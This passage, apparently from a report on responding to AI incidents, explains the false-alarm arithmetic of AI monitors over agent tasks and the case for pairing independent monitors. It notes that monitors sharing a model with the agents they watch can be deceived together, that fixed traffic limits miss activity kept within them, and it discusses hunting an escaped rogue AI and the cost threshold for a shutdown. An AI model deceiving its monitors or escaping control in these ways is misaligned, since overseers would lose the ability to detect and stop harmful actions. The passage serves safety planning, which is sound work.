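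False alarms are a problem even for smaller responses. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, one of them dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous tasks and wrongly stops one harmless task in 1,000 will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. If the company stops a task only when two such monitors, working independently, both flag it, false alarms fall to about one a day, and the pair still catches 81% of dangerous tasks.

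That improvement depends on the monitors being independent. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second monitor removes few false alarms. If the agents they watch also use that model, an agent that has learned to deceive one monitor may be able to deceive both. A company can reduce this risk by combining AI monitors with simpler checks, such as fixed limits on network traffic, though these miss anything that stays within the limits.

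Responders could also use AI to hunt down an AI that has escaped. Vermeer, who studied the options for RAND in 2025, considers such tools speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too. He thinks existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, and that countries should coordinate their plans before a crisis.

Preparations that make a shutdown less harmful also make it easier to order one early. If a shutdown would cost $10 billion and reliably prevent $1 trillion in damage, it is worth ordering once the chance of that damage exceeds 1%. If backup power and food reserves cut the cost to $2 billion, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Officials can then act on weaker evidence and spend less of the warning time confirming the threat.
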